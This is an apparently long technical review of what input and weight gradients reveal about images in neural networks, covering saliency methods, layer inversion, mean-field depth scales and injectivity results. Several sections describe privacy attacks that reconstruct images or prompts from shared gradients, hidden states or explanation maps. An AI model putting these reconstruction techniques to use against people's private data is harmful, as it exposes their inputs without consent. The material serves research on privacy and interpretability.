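Averaging the gradient with SmoothGrad made it more stable but not much better at locating objects when Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-50, small changes to the photograph altered the plain gradient by up to 95 percent of its length and the SmoothGrad map by up to 64 percent. SmoothGrad also reduced "infidelity", the squared error from using a map to predict how the logit changes when patches of the photograph are replaced with random values, from 83 to 67. But on mosaics of several photographs, the score for how well the maps concentrated on the target class barely rose, from 0.634 to 0.640.

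At each step of their attacks, Peng and colleagues averaged the gradients of 50 altered copies of the image. In one version they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the pixel range, and in another they used slight crops, mirror images and rotations of up to 5 degrees. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, attack success rose from 86.08 percent to 88.41 percent with noise and 91.32 percent with transformations. Both methods also helped against the other two networks and on a second set of faces. Peng and colleagues think transformations work better because classifiers are rarely trained on noisy images. Better alignment could explain the improvement, but averaging over transformations also steers the attack towards faces that the classifier still identifies after cropping and rotation, which could help even if the gradient were no clearer.

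### Softening the gates in the backward pass

Satkiewicz and colleagues approximate such an average with a single backward pass. If small changes to the image make a unit's pre-activation vary around z with standard deviation τ, its gate is on with probability Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They replace the hard gate with this probability, using τ = 0.6.

| Pre-activation z | Hard gate | Soft gate |
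|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.98 |

They soften max-pooling in a similar way, using a softmax to divide the error signal among the positions in a neighbourhood. With their setting of 0.3, two positions with values 1.0 and 0.9 receive 58 and 42 percent of the signal, whereas ordinary backpropagation sends all of it to the first. The argument from averages assumes that units vary independently, which is at best approximately true.

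The full method, PullbackAscent, then follows the softened direction:

1. Run the normal forward pass, with hard gates, and store the pre-activations.
2. Run the backward pass from the logit of a chosen class, with soft gates.
3. Scale the result to length 1, multiply it by 20 and add it to the image.
4. Repeat from the altered image, usually for five steps in total. The map is the difference between the final and the original image.

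The forward pass and the predictions for a given image do not change. But the softened direction is not the derivative of the network's loss or of any of its logits, so the picture is further from the true gradient than SmoothGrad's.

In ResNet-50, a single softened backward pass reduced infidelity from 83 to 6, and the map's largest change under small perturbations from 95 to 12 percent. The result depends on how soft the ReLU gates are, with infidelity at 25.5 for τ = 0.3 and 7.8 for τ = 0.4. Making the pooling almost hard again left infidelity at 5.8, so softening the ReLU gates accounts for most of this improvement, while soft pooling mainly makes the map more stable. The softened map can do better than the true derivative on the infidelity test because the derivative is accurate only for tiny changes, and the test replaces whole patches.

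The new backward pass improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened them in seven, across three networks, four ways of computing maps and five measures. Gains were less consistent in the transformer, where Satkiewicz and colleagues softened no gates and only treated attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants. The results suggest that much of the noise in convolutional networks comes from hard gates that hide an orderly pattern in the trained weights, and not only from leftovers in the weights.

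PullbackAscent produces much sharper pictures than following the ordinary gradient does. But each picture is the altered photograph, which still shows the original, so only the added pattern is evidence. When the chosen class was "ostrich", necks, beaks and eyes appeared in photographs without ostriches. Such patterns resemble the chosen class more than they resemble the input.

Satkiewicz and colleagues do not report a control with random weights. Guided backpropagation reproduces the photograph in a random network because it discards negative signals. Soft gates keep both positive and negative signals, so in a random fully connected network the contributions should cancel and leave noise. The result is harder to predict for a random ResNet-50, because softening the gates has a similar effect to averaging, and SmoothGrad's averaging brought out faint edges even in a random network. The ostrich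 features would almost certainly disappear, because neither the photograph nor the random weights contain them. Sharper outlines of objects in the photograph might remain.

Their check on the choice of class does not settle this. In ResNet-50, the average correlation between the maps for the correct class and a random other class was 0.002 with the ordinary gradient and 0.21 with PullbackAscent. They attribute the increase to visual features that classes share. Outlines of the photograph that appear whichever class is chosen would also raise the correlation. Running PullbackAscent on a re-initialised network would help to distinguish the two explanations.

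## How much of the image survives the forward pass?

An untrained network's input gradient could look like noise because the network loses information about the image during the forward pass. If a layer's activations were almost the same for every photograph, the gates above it would be too, and they could add little information about the image to the gradient. This could happen only in the upper layers, because the first layer computes its gates directly from the pixels, and the backward pass also uses those gates.

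### Recovering an image from one layer

Layer inversion tests how much a layer's activations reveal about an image. The experimenter runs a photograph through the network and stores the activations at one layer. A second image starts as random pixel values, and gradient descent changes it until its activations at that layer match the stored ones. If the second image looks like the photograph, the activations contained enough information to reconstruct it. If it doesn't, the activations may lack that information, or gradient descent may have failed to recover it.

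Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied inversion to trained convolutional networks and found that several layers retain photographically accurate information. Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, compared trained networks with untrained ones. If a is the photograph and O(x) stands for the layer's activations for an image x, each step of his search replaces x with

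x − ε ∇ₓ Σ_i |O_i(x) − O_i(a)|

where ε is the step size. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the search starts from random values close to 0.7. In his main comparison, Badger also blurred the image slightly after each step. Leaving out the blur did not change which details he could recover.

The steps of this search also use input gradients, but of the mismatch instead of the classification loss. Suppose the layer is a random matrix W and the mismatch is ½‖W(x − a)‖², where x is the current image and a is the photograph. Its gradient is WᵀW(x − a). On average over the random weights, WᵀW is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the gradient is a multiple of x − a, plus noise. With the classification loss, the signal that reaches Wᵀ comes from random weights in higher layers and has no such relation to W. The same random layer can therefore produce a gradient that looks like a picture for the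 mismatch and like static for the classification loss.

### A Dalmatian in ResNet50

Badger's main test image was a 299×299 photograph of a Dalmatian, which has a clear outline and an irregular pattern of spots. He inverted each of ResNet50's five stages, Conv1 to Conv5, in an untrained network and in one trained on ImageNet.

| Stage | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 to Conv3 | the dog with its spots, less clear at each stage | clearer copies, with the original spots |
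| Conv4 | no spots | a dog with different spots |
| Conv5 | the least information about the photograph | a cartoon-like dog with different spots |

The early stages of the trained network also gave a sharper picture of a Tesla coil, which is not among the ImageNet classes, so the improvement does not depend on having seen the object. But it does depend on training with natural images. Badger trained another ResNet50 to assign 10,000 images of random noise to 100 arbitrary classes. This network's pictures of the Tesla coil were no clearer in the early stages than the untrained network's, and from Conv3 onwards they looked like the noise in its training set.

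He concludes that early layers learn filters that narrow down which images could have produced their activations, while deep layers map any input onto patterns from training. The first conclusion fits the sharper pictures well. The second is harder to establish by inversion, because every step of the search adds a combination of the network's learned weight patterns to the image. Where the activations leave the image undetermined, the result depends on those patterns and on the starting point. The new spots at Conv4 are therefore good evidence that the activations did not lead the search to the real spots, but weaker evidence that they encode different ones.

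The untrained ResNet50 may also not be representative of untrained networks in general. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reports reconstructions of high perceptual quality from a VGG network with random weights. Random weights alone do not prevent reconstruction, so the ResNet50 result may depend on that network's design or on the details of Badger's search.

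### Matching activations and the wrong picture

To check whether the search had failed, Badger added faint random noise to the photograph and measured how far this moved the activations. Even in the deep stages of untrained networks, the recovered image's activations were closer to the photograph's than the noisy copy's were. Yet the recovered image looked nothing like the photograph, even though the noisy copy was almost indistinguishable from it. The same happened in ResNet18 and ResNet152.

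Badger also tracked both distances during the search. At Conv2 of an untrained ResNet50, the distance between the activations fell exponentially while the distance between the images rose. At Conv5 this divergence was stronger, and it remained after training. Badger infers that the gradient was effective at reducing the distance between the activations, and that many different images have nearly the same activations.

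A 299×299 colour photograph has 268,203 values and Conv5 has only about 205,000 outputs, so no continuous function can give every image different activations at Conv5. The web version of *Input Representations and Depth* treats Conv5 as larger than the input, but its figure of 89,401 input values counts each pixel once instead of once for each of the three colour channels.

Conv4 has more than 369,000 outputs, which is more than the number of pixel values in the photograph, so the count alone doesn't show whether information is lost. But ReLU sets some of the outputs to zero. If more than about 27 percent are zero, fewer positive outputs remain than pixel values, and some small changes to the photograph have no effect on the activations. Badger does not report the percentage of zeros.

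His clearest evidence comes from the first stage. The first convolution has over a million outputs, and inverting it gave a nearly perfect copy of the photograph whether or not the network was trained. After normalisation and max-pooling, the copy was visibly worse, especially in the untrained network. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the layers above don't receive the smaller ones.

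### Invertible in theory but not in practice

Even a layer that gives every image different activations can be very hard to invert. Suppose a layer takes a two-pixel image, multiplies the first pixel by 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. Dividing the first activation by 0.001 recovers the image exactly. If the target is (0.9, 0.5), its activations are (0.0009, 0.5).

| Guess | Activations | Distance from the image | Distance from the activations |
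|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.51) | (0.0009, 0.51) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | (0.0001, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.0008 |

The second guess gets the first pixel badly wrong, but its activations match more than ten times better. Gradient descent on half the squared distance, with step size 1, corrects the second pixel in one step but removes only a millionth of the first pixel's error per step, so halving that error takes about 693,000 steps. Rounding also matters, because an error of 0.001 in the first activation changes the recovered first pixel by 1, the whole range from black to white.

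The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest. Here it is 1,000. It can grow quickly with depth, since three layers that each shrink the first pixel by a factor of 10 together have the same effect as this one layer.

To separate exact from practical invertibility, Badger used untrained fully connected networks without activation functions. He reduced the Dalmatian image to 29×29 pixels (2,523 values) and varied the width of the first hidden layer. With 3,000 units, the error kept falling, to a distance of 0.1 after 200,000 steps. With 2,000 units, the image did not improve between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, although the activations kept matching more closely.

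Linear algebra predicts this. The image can change in 2,523 directions, and changes in at least 523 of them have no effect on the output of a layer with 2,000 units. Gradient descent never moves the image in those directions, so the starting error there remains however long the search runs. For random weights, the remaining error is about 21 percent of the starting squared error, or 46 percent of the starting error's length. Accurate recovery therefore requires every layer to be at least as wide as the input.

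When all layers were wide enough, adding more of them still made the recovered image worse after a fixed number of steps. Increasing the steps from 500 to 10,000 made up for this, so here depth only slowed the search. Badger also inverted such a network directly by multiplying with the inverse of each weight matrix, which required 64-bit numbers. After he added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the output, the median distance between the recovered image and the original exceeded 40,000. Two valid images of this size can be at most about 50 apart, which means most of these solutions were not valid images. A gradient search that started from valid pixel values came within 2.84 of the original after 220 steps, so knowing the range of the pixels helps a great deal.

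Badger also found that widening the later layers gives better pictures even when they are already wider than the input. He attributes this to a more accurate gradient, since the wider layers cannot add information about the image. A likely reason is that wider layers are better conditioned. A 2,523 × 2,523 matrix of random weights typically has a condition number around 10,000, compared with about 6 for a matrix with twice as many outputs as inputs.

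He argues that the main problem in ResNet50 is that many images share exactly the same activations, because poor conditioning would not make the image worse as its activations get closer to the photograph's. But in a linear network, neither problem makes the image worse. The mismatch in activations is then a convex function of the image with a minimum at the photograph, so sufficiently small steps never increase the distance to the photograph. The increase in ResNet50 must come from its nonlinear layers or from steps that were too large, so it isn't evidence that shared activations matter more than poor conditioning. The output counts and the effect of pooling are better evidence for his view.

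### How wide a ReLU layer has to be

Badger reasons that if half of a layer's ReLUs are off, the layer needs twice as many units as inputs, so each layer would have to be twice as wide as the one before it.

The factor of two is about right for a typical photograph and one random layer. Each positive output gives one linear equation, and n equations are enough to solve for n pixel values. With random weights and no biases, each unit has a positive output with probability one half, so slightly more than 2n units are almost always enough when n is large.

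The width doesn't have to double at every layer, though. Near a given photograph, the first layer's activations vary in only n directions, because the photograph has only n pixels. The second layer has to preserve those n directions, not all 2n dimensions of its input space. Layers with a constant width of a little more than 2n can therefore distinguish a typical photograph from its neighbours, although poor conditioning may make the differences tiny.

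A stricter requirement is that a layer is one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs have the same activations. A typical input turns on about half of the units, but some inputs turn on far fewer. If any input turns on fewer than n units, the layer is not one-to-one. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that large layers with Gaussian weights are not one-to-one if they have fewer than about 3.4n units. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses a model from statistical physics to predict that the threshold is about 6.698n, lower than the 8.34n that earlier work had conjectured.

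Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, proves that as n grows, the probability that the layer is one-to-one tends to zero below a sharp threshold and to one above it. He proves that the threshold lies between 4 and 7, which rules out 8.34, and his numerical calculations also put it near 6.698. At that value, a layer needs roughly 16,900 units to be one-to-one on images the size of Badger's small Dalmatian, compared with about 5,050 to recover a typical image of that size. Weights chosen for the purpose need far fewer units than random ones. A layer that outputs relu(x) and relu(−x) needs only 2n, because relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

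These results show that a gradient can look like static even when the forward pass preserves the image. A large random layer with more than seven units per pixel is almost certainly one-to-one, so its activations determine the image, but with random output weights its gradient still looks like static. Badger's Conv5 results also suggest that loss of image detail does not distinguish untrained from trained networks, because both lose detail at that layer.

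### How far differences travel through random layers

Mean-field theory replaces sums over many random weights with averages to describe how very wide random networks transform their inputs. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) uses it to calculate how many layers a difference between two inputs can pass through. The paper builds on *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), which introduced the approach.

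They consider fully connected networks with N units per layer, weights of variance σ_w²/N and random biases. For two inputs, they follow the correlation c between the pre-activations from layer to layer. What happens depends on

χ = σ_w² · average of φ′(z)²

where φ is the activation function and z is a typical pre-activation. A layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference, and of the error signal on the way back, by about χ.

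- If χ is below 1, all inputs become more and more alike and c approaches 1. Gradients vanish with depth.
- If χ is above 1, small differences grow until every pair of inputs has the same correlation, which is less than 1. Gradients explode.
- If χ is exactly 1, the network is at the boundary, and differences can travel much further.

Away from the boundary, the difference between the correlation c and its final value c* shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers and ξ is the depth scale. After six depth scales, only about 0.25 percent of that difference is left, so the correlation is almost the same however similar the two inputs were. The same depth scale determines over how many layers the gradients of two inputs stay correlated.

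Schoenholz and colleagues tested this by training networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They could train networks up to about 6ξ layers deep, on both datasets and with different training algorithms. They have no explanation for the factor of six. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the boundary case, because two copies of the same image then pass through different networks. Switching off only 1 percent of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

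The difference between two images can shrink toward zero with depth without being lost. Tanh is invertible, so a tanh network with square random weight matrices is one-to-one at any depth in exact arithmetic. But once the differences are smaller than the rounding errors, they can't be used to tell the images apart. The depth scale therefore measures how well the image can be recovered in practice.

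Schoenholz and colleagues note that their theory does not cover ReLUs or convolutions. For a wide random ReLU layer without biases, *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) derives the angle θ′ between two outputs from the angle θ between the inputs:

cos θ′ = ((π − θ) cos θ + sin θ) / π

Applying the formula repeatedly to two perpendicular inputs gives the following angles.

| ReLU layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 100 |
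|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 90° | 71° | 60° | 43° | 29° | 16° | 5° |

*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) studies this shrinking in detail, and *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) also finds that correlations between inputs rise from layer to layer with He initialisation. However, the angle falls only in proportion to 1/l, much more slowly than the exponential decay in the other theory. Small angles hardly shrink, so two inputs 1° apart are still 0.96° apart after 24 layers.

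So a random ReLU network makes very different images more similar but mostly preserves the differences between similar ones. This gives little reason to expect the Dalmatian's spots to disappear in a network of moderate depth. But the formula leaves out pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections, all of which ResNet50 has.

### Language models and distinct prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, make a much stronger claim about language models. These models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a vector, called the hidden state, at each one. The paper proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. This holds for random initial weights and after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

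Their proof has three steps:

1. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between the final states is a smooth function of the weights. More precisely it is real-analytic, which means that it equals its own power series around every point.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights that separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state.
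3. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the distribution of the weights but cannot squeeze it onto a set with no volume, so training does not create collisions.

They also looked for collisions in practice. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same final state in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶.

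The theorem does not apply to Badger's networks because it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. If two inputs each turn off every unit in a ReLU layer, the layer outputs only zeros for both, and this can happen with positive probability. The theorem also covers a finite set of prompts, whereas the images in Badger's search vary continuously. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

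Being one-to-one on a finite set is also a weak property. There are finitely many digital photographs of a given size, so with probability one, a single random weighted sum of the pixels is different for each of them, and in theory that one number identifies the photograph. But a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, while there are 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of just 28×28 pixels. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, also notes that real models have finite precision. The measured distances between prompts are therefore more informative than the theorem about whether a prompt can be recovered in practice.

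Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts in practice with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the hidden states at all positions. Each state depends only on the current token and those before it, so SIPIT can find the tokens in order, trying candidates for each one until it reproduces the state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Images can't be recovered this way, because a photograph's pixels enter the network all at once.

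A failed search can easily look like missing information. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search, optimising a continuous vector for each token of a 10-token prompt and then looking for the nearest real tokens. They recovered 66.9 percent of the prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5 percent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The hidden states were the same kind in both cases, so most of the failures in the first case came from the search.

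### What a learned decoder recovers

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder network to predict photographs from the activations of a trained AlexNet, rather than running gradient descent on the image. Training minimises the squared error over many photographs, so the decoder's optimal output is the average of all natural images that could have produced the given activations. Details that the activations determine are sharp in this average, and the rest is blurred.

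The decoder's pictures from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but the decoder still recovered the colours and rough position of objects even from the 1,000 logits of the last layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions of the upper layers, which used gradient descent, looked sharper but lost the colours and positions, even though the activations still contained that information.

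Decoders can also supply information that the activations lack. When Dosovitskiy and Brox computed image descriptors from greyscale photographs, the decoder still coloured grass and sky correctly because it had learned their usual colours. A plausible colour therefore does not prove that the activations contain it. To check whether AlexNet's activations contain colour, they changed a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue. The decoder recovered the right colour from the last layer each time, which it could not have done from the usual colour of apples. Most of the information came from the small probabilities of unlikely classes, not from the top five predictions.

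Training AlexNet's own weights along with the decoder's to reproduce images made the reconstructions from the upper layers much better. AlexNet's architecture can therefore preserve more of the image than it does after training for classification. All of these experiments used trained networks. Training a decoder on the Conv4 activations of an untrained ResNet50 would show whether the Dalmatian's spots are missing from those activations or gradient descent just cannot find them.

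Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all the positive activations in a layer with the same value, so that only the pattern of active and inactive units remained. In the first fully connected layer, this hardly changed the quality of the reconstruction. Nearly everything the decoder could recover about the photograph from that layer was therefore in the on/off pattern, which the backward pass reuses as gates when it computes the input gradient. The pattern was less informative in the networks trained to reproduce images, so training for classification with dropout, and not ReLUs alone, seems to make it informative.

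## How much of the image survives the backward pass?

One backward pass produces gradients for both the weights and the input, and the two can contain very different amounts of information about the image. The weight gradient of a fully connected first layer determines the image exactly, whether or not the network is trained. The input gradient of a ReLU network can at most narrow down the possible images, though it can do so considerably even when it looks like noise.

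### One division returns the image

Suppose that the first layer computes z = Wx + b and that δ is its error signal. Raising a bias by a small amount raises the pre-activation by the same amount, so

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ and ∂L/∂b = δ

Each row of the weight gradient is the image multiplied by one entry of the error signal δ, and the bias gradient is δ itself. Dividing a row by its matching entry of δ therefore returns the image, as long as that entry isn't zero. For example, if the image is (3, 1) and δ is (0.2, −0.5), the rows of the weight gradient are (0.6, 0.2) and (−1.5, −0.5). Dividing the first row by 0.2 or the second by −0.5 gives (3, 1).

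| Unit | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (−1.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | (3, 1) |

The division doesn't use the weights, so it works the same before and after training. It needs only one unit with a nonzero error signal, so it fails only if every entry of δ is zero, for example because all the gates are off, or so small that the computer rounds it to zero. If the gradient is an average over several images, the division returns a weighted mixture of them.

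Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) prove in *Inverting Gradients* that the same idea works at any depth in a fully connected network if at least one layer has biases. The division gives that layer's input. Multiplying the layer's error signal by its transposed weights gives the derivative with respect to that input, which replaces the bias gradient in the division one layer down. Repeating this recovers the image, but these further steps require the weights.

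The input gradient of the two-pixel example is very different. If the two units have the weights (1, −1) and (0, 2), it is

0.2 · (1, −1) − 0.5 · (0, 2) = (0.2, −1.2)

Someone who knows the weights can solve this equation for the error signal and get (0.2, −0.5) back. But the equation doesn't contain the factor x, which made the division possible.

### Weight gradients of convolutional networks

Most image classifiers start with a convolution, where the division no longer recovers the image. A filter's weight gradient is a weighted sum of image patches, so dividing it by the bias gradient gives only a weighted average of those patches. But the network has many filters in many layers, and together their derivatives usually far outnumber the pixel values.

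Researchers have studied how much these derivatives reveal because of federated learning, in which several parties train a network together and share weight gradients instead of their data. The usual test resembles layer inversion, but it searches for an image that matches the weight gradient instead of the activations. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures from a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The results varied greatly between photographs. Two pictures of tench, a fish, came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan was almost entirely unusable.

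They also compared trained and untrained networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average accuracy of the reconstructions as peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the mean squared error. The older search matches the gradient's size and direction, and the newer one matches only its direction.

| Network | Search | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
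| Small convolutional network | older | 46.25 | 13.24 |
| Small convolutional network | newer | 18.00 | 18.08 |
| ResNet | older | 10.29 | 6.90 |
| ResNet | newer | 19.83 | 13.95 |

At 46 decibels, a typical pixel is wrong by about half a percent of the range from black to white. At 20 decibels the error is about 10 percent, and at 14 it is about 20 percent. Training made the reconstructions less accurate in three of the four rows and left them unchanged in the other. So at least as much of the image could be recovered from the weight gradients of the untrained networks, whose input gradients normally look like static, as from those of the trained ones. The results also differ greatly between the two searches, so these figures depend heavily on the search as well as on the gradient.

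Geiping and colleagues nevertheless found that the trained ResNet's reconstructions looked better. In their ImageNet examples, trained networks added features typical of the class, such as bluer feathers on a capercaillie. The networks also moved or duplicated objects, which Geiping and colleagues attribute to training on shifted and cropped copies of the photographs. A reconstruction can therefore look more like a natural photograph but match the original less closely.

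Trained models have smaller gradients than untrained ones. Scaling a gradient down removes no information unless rounding destroys the digits, though *Beyond Gradients* (2022) treats smaller gradients as less informative. Geiping and colleagues reconstructed the images with the smallest and the largest gradients in two trained networks. The larger gradient gave the better picture in three of four pairs. In the fourth, the smaller gradient did better, with 18.04 decibels for a gradient of size 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ and 14.85 for one of size 250. Size may matter mainly because some of the search methods used to reconstruct images handle tiny gradients badly.

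The kind of training also matters. In *See through Gradients* (2021), a ResNet-50 trained without labels gave better reconstructions than one with standard training. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (Mo, Borovykh and colleagues, 2021) found that training for more epochs did not significantly reduce what an attacker could extract.

### Modern networks and failed searches

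Recent results are much less favourable to reconstruction. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a single image with a known label from its gradient, using five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet. Only Swin-T, a transformer, gave a partly recognisable picture. Two others gave traces of colour, and two gave almost pure noise. Three object detectors also resisted reconstruction when their gradients were computed in training mode.

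Small design choices had large effects on whether the image could be reconstructed from the gradient. In training mode, a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution gave recognisable pictures, while one that normalises afterwards did not. The second network also gave recognisable pictures once its normalisation layers used fixed statistics. In training mode, the statistics depend on the image and also affect the gradient, which made the image harder to reconstruct.

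Valadi and colleagues tried to determine whether failed reconstructions were due to missing information or to the search. They moved in small steps from random noise to the true image and checked, at regular points, whether the step towards the image improved the match more than any of ten random steps of the same length. For the detector YOLOv8-nano in training mode, at least one random step did better in 97 percent of the checks. With fixed statistics, no random step ever did better, and the search found faint but visible structure. It did so only with 64-bit numbers, because the mismatch varied by about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole path. With 32-bit numbers the search produced a uniform picture, which one could easily have mistaken for evidence that the information was missing.

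They suggest that the information in the gradients limits reconstruction more than the search does, but acknowledge that their results don't prove it. They tested the search's path to the image, but a gradient can determine an image that no simple search would reach. They also excluded searches that use learned knowledge of what photographs look like, which can be considerably stronger. The ImageNet classifiers were all trained, so the results don't show whether untrained versions would also resist reconstruction.

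### What the input gradient leaves open

When the weights are known, the input gradient of a ReLU network depends on the image through the gates and the output error. Each first-layer gate gives one linear inequality, because the unit is on only if w·x + b is positive. Once the lower gates are fixed, the gates in higher layers and the pooling switches give further linear inequalities. Together, these inequalities confine the image to a region with flat sides but don't determine it exactly.

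Inside this region, only the output error can change, and for C classes that error contains at most C − 1 independent numbers. With five kinds of flower and 196,608 pixel values, one can therefore alter almost any photograph slightly in at least 196,604 independent directions without changing its input gradient. Recovering the exact image from its gradient is impossible without further knowledge about the image, in both trained and untrained networks.

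A linear network has no gates, so its input gradient reveals only those C − 1 numbers. Its weight gradient still contains the complete image, because the division works as it does in any other fully connected layer.

The region can nevertheless be small. Suppose the earlier first layer, with 16 filters at every position, uses random 3×3 colour filters without biases, and the photograph is mid-grey around some pixel. Each of that pixel's three colour values feeds 144 gates. Changing one value by a tenth of the full range turns each patch containing the pixel by about 2°, which usually flips at least one gate and flips between one and two on average. Changing it by one of 255 brightness levels flips only about 0.07 gates on average, so it usually flips none.

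Someone who sees only the input gradient must first work out which gates were on. This was easy in the two-pixel example because the recovered error signal (0.2, −0.5) has no zeros, which means both units were on. If the biases are zero, then x₁ > x₂ > 0, which is true of the actual image (3, 1) but also of (5, 2).

The same calculation works in a much larger untrained network. Suppose that it has one hidden layer of Gaussian weights without biases, with half as many units as pixel values, and that the pixel values average zero. The input gradient then supplies twice as many equations as there are unknown error signals, so one can solve for all of them and see which units were on. Adding the weight vectors of the units that were on and subtracting those of the units that were off gives a picture whose typical cosine with the image is

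√(2m / (2m + πd))

for m units and d pixel values. With m = d/2 this is 0.49. For a 256×256 colour photograph, the input gradient's own typical cosine is only 0.0023. So static in this untrained network's gradient contains enough information for a grainy but recognisable copy of the photograph, provided one knows the weights.

This method has too many unknowns when the network has more hidden units than the image has pixel values, and with more layers the gates multiply one another. In these cases, it is unclear how much of the image anyone could recover.

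### The data-processing inequality

One might use the data-processing inequality to argue that information about the image is lost. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By the inequality, a quantity Z computed from Y alone cannot have more mutual information with the image than Y has. In a plain forward pass, each layer receives only the output of the layer below, so information about the image cannot increase from one layer to the next.

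Mo and colleagues point out that each step of the backward pass also uses values from the forward pass, so this reasoning does not carry over simply. In a classifier with two classes, the backward pass starts from a single number. At the first layer, the error signal also contains a pattern of zeros that reflects thousands of gates. The backward pass can therefore gain information about the image as it moves toward the input.

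The inequality does apply to the last step, which only multiplies the first layer's error signal by fixed weights. In the example with half as many units as pixels, this step is reversible, so it loses no information. The inequality also means that no decoder can extract more information about the image than the gradient contains. But it sets only an upper limit, of the same kind for trained and untrained networks, and does not determine whether the gradient looks like the image.

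Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted photograph still contains the photograph, however long decryption would take. Mo and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of decoders can extract. Further processing can increase usable information. For a decoder with limited computing power, an untrained network's gradient could contain little usable information even if its mutual information with the image were high.

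### A decoder for input gradients

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the input gradients of a random network. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest experiment, in which decoders were trained on the predictions and explanation maps of small trained classifiers. On photographs of facial expressions, decoders that received both the predictions and the gradient reconstructed faces better than those that received only the predictions. Of the four kinds of map, gradient times input gave the best results, as one would expect, since it multiplies the gradient by the image itself.

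The decoder reconstructs the photograph given to the classifier, even if that photograph was not in the classifier's training set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, stresses that this risk exists even if the model has memorised nothing. *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures* (2019), an earlier experiment, uses a decoder to reconstruct MNIST digits from 100 numbers. Each number is the size of the smallest step along a fixed random direction that changes the model's prediction. These numbers also measure sensitivity, but again in a trained model.

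For the missing test, one would fix the weights of a random network, compute the input gradients of many photographs, train a decoder on the pairs and evaluate it on new photographs. Several comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- A decoder that receives only the label and the predicted probabilities would show how much it can guess without the gates.
- A decoder that receives the gates directly would show whether the difficulty lies in reading them from the gradient.
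- The same network after training would show whether training makes the photograph easier or harder to recover.
- New random weights for every photograph, hidden from the decoder, should make recovery from a fully connected network almost impossible, because its gradients then look statistically alike for all images.

If a decoder recovered details from the gradient that it could not have guessed from other photographs, that would prove the gradient contains them. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a better decoder might still succeed.

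In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) first trained an autoencoder on about 92 million photographs. They then placed it in front of a fixed, trained ImageNet classifier and used the gradients of the classifier's loss to adjust only the autoencoder's decoder. The decoder thus learned to produce the kind of picture that this network classifies best.

Passing photographs through the original autoencoder lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.02 to 71.19 percent, and the adjusted decoder raised it to 74.94 percent. AlexNet's decoder gave the pictures a pink hue, and both AlexNet's and ResNet-50's decoders added a checkerboard pattern. VGG-16 classified about 1 percent of the pictures from AlexNet's decoder correctly, while ResNet-50 classified 73 percent of those from VGG-16's decoder correctly.

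Palacio and colleagues attribute these differences to how much of the input each classifier uses. The gradients clearly contain information about what a particular classifier needs. But the decoder received the photograph through the encoder, so the experiment does not measure how much of the photograph one could recover from a gradient. The low accuracies may also reflect unfamiliar patterns, such as the checkerboard, as well as missing details.

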